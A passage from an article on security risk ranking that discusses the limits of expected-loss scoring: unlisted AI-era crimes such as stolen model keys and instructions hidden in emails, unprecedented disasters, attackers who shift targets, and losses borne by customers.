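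The list of 18 crimes didn't include stolen model access or instructions hidden in emails that an assistant reads. In 2019 few people had model access worth stealing or an assistant that could read their email. A scoring method can rank only the crimes on its list, so a company should look for crimes to add whenever it gives an agent a new permission.

### Disasters that nobody has attempted

For a rare disaster, the chance of an attempt may be impossible to estimate from experience. If no one has attempted an attack in n independent company-years, the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly chance of an attempt is about 3/n. After 300 company-years without an attempt, the chance could be as high as 1%. If an attempt had a 10% chance of success and would cause $1 billion of damage, the expected loss could be between zero and $1 million a year. New models can also raise the chance of an attempt,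 which makes the older years less informative.

Averages of past losses are misleading too. A company that loses $100,000 in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other has an average yearly loss of about $1.1 million. But after ten years, there is a 90% chance that it has never had the bad year and believes the average is $100,000. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risks like this, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

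Expected loss also treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100,000. Most companies could pay the $100,000, but many wouldn't survive losing the billion.

Feasibility is the better rule in these cases, because defenders can test it and can't safely wait for the first attempt. OpenAI's bounty for jailbreaks on biology questions follows this reasoning. Similarly, the US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, regardless of how else the manufacturer could spend the money.

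Imagined disasters could use up the whole budget. A company could guard against this by requiring a complete script for each one, with some evidence that every step is possible.

### Attackers who respond to the ranking

A ranking can become less accurate because defenders act on it. Suppose the online shop spends $10,000 on a safeguard that halves the risk of stolen model access, and expects this to reduce its losses by $15,000. Some of the thieves the safeguard keeps out may try to steal customer data instead. If that raises the chance of attempted data theft from 5% to 6%, the shop's expected loss from data theft rises by $4,000. The safeguard then saves $11,000, only $1,000 more than it costs. If the chance rises to 7%, the safeguard saves $7,000, which is less than it costs.

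The shop should therefore estimate what attackers would try next if blocked before it buys a safeguard. A single safeguard might cover both routes, such as keeping the customer database out of reach of anyone who steals a model key.

Attackers can also read public scores such as EPSS, and might choose a low-scoring flaw because fewer defenders will have fixed it. Skilled intruders may well do this. Criminals who avoid extra work have less reason to, but that will change as exploits become easier to develop, and rankings will need more frequent updates.

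### When someone else bears the loss

The worked example assumed that the shop would bear the whole $2 million loss from a data theft. Suppose instead that the shop would bear $200,000 and its customers would bear the rest through fraud and wasted time. The shop's own expected loss is then $2,000 a year. Halving it saves the shop $1,000, so the shop has no financial reason to buy the $5,000 safeguard, even though the safeguard would save the shop and its customers $10,000 in total. The shop would break even only if it bore half of the total loss.

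This can also happen with stolen keys. The French-speaking activist's campaign used some of the key owners' computing, but it also put other people's political opinions in a searchable database, and those people had no control over how well the owners protected their keys.

A software company that publishes keys by mistake could rank the problem low and be right about its own losses, but that ranking would leave out its customers' losses. A regulator or insurer that used the ranking would leave them out too. Anyone who publishes an expected loss should state whose losses it includes, and a company that ranks threats for itself could put its customers' losses in a separate column.
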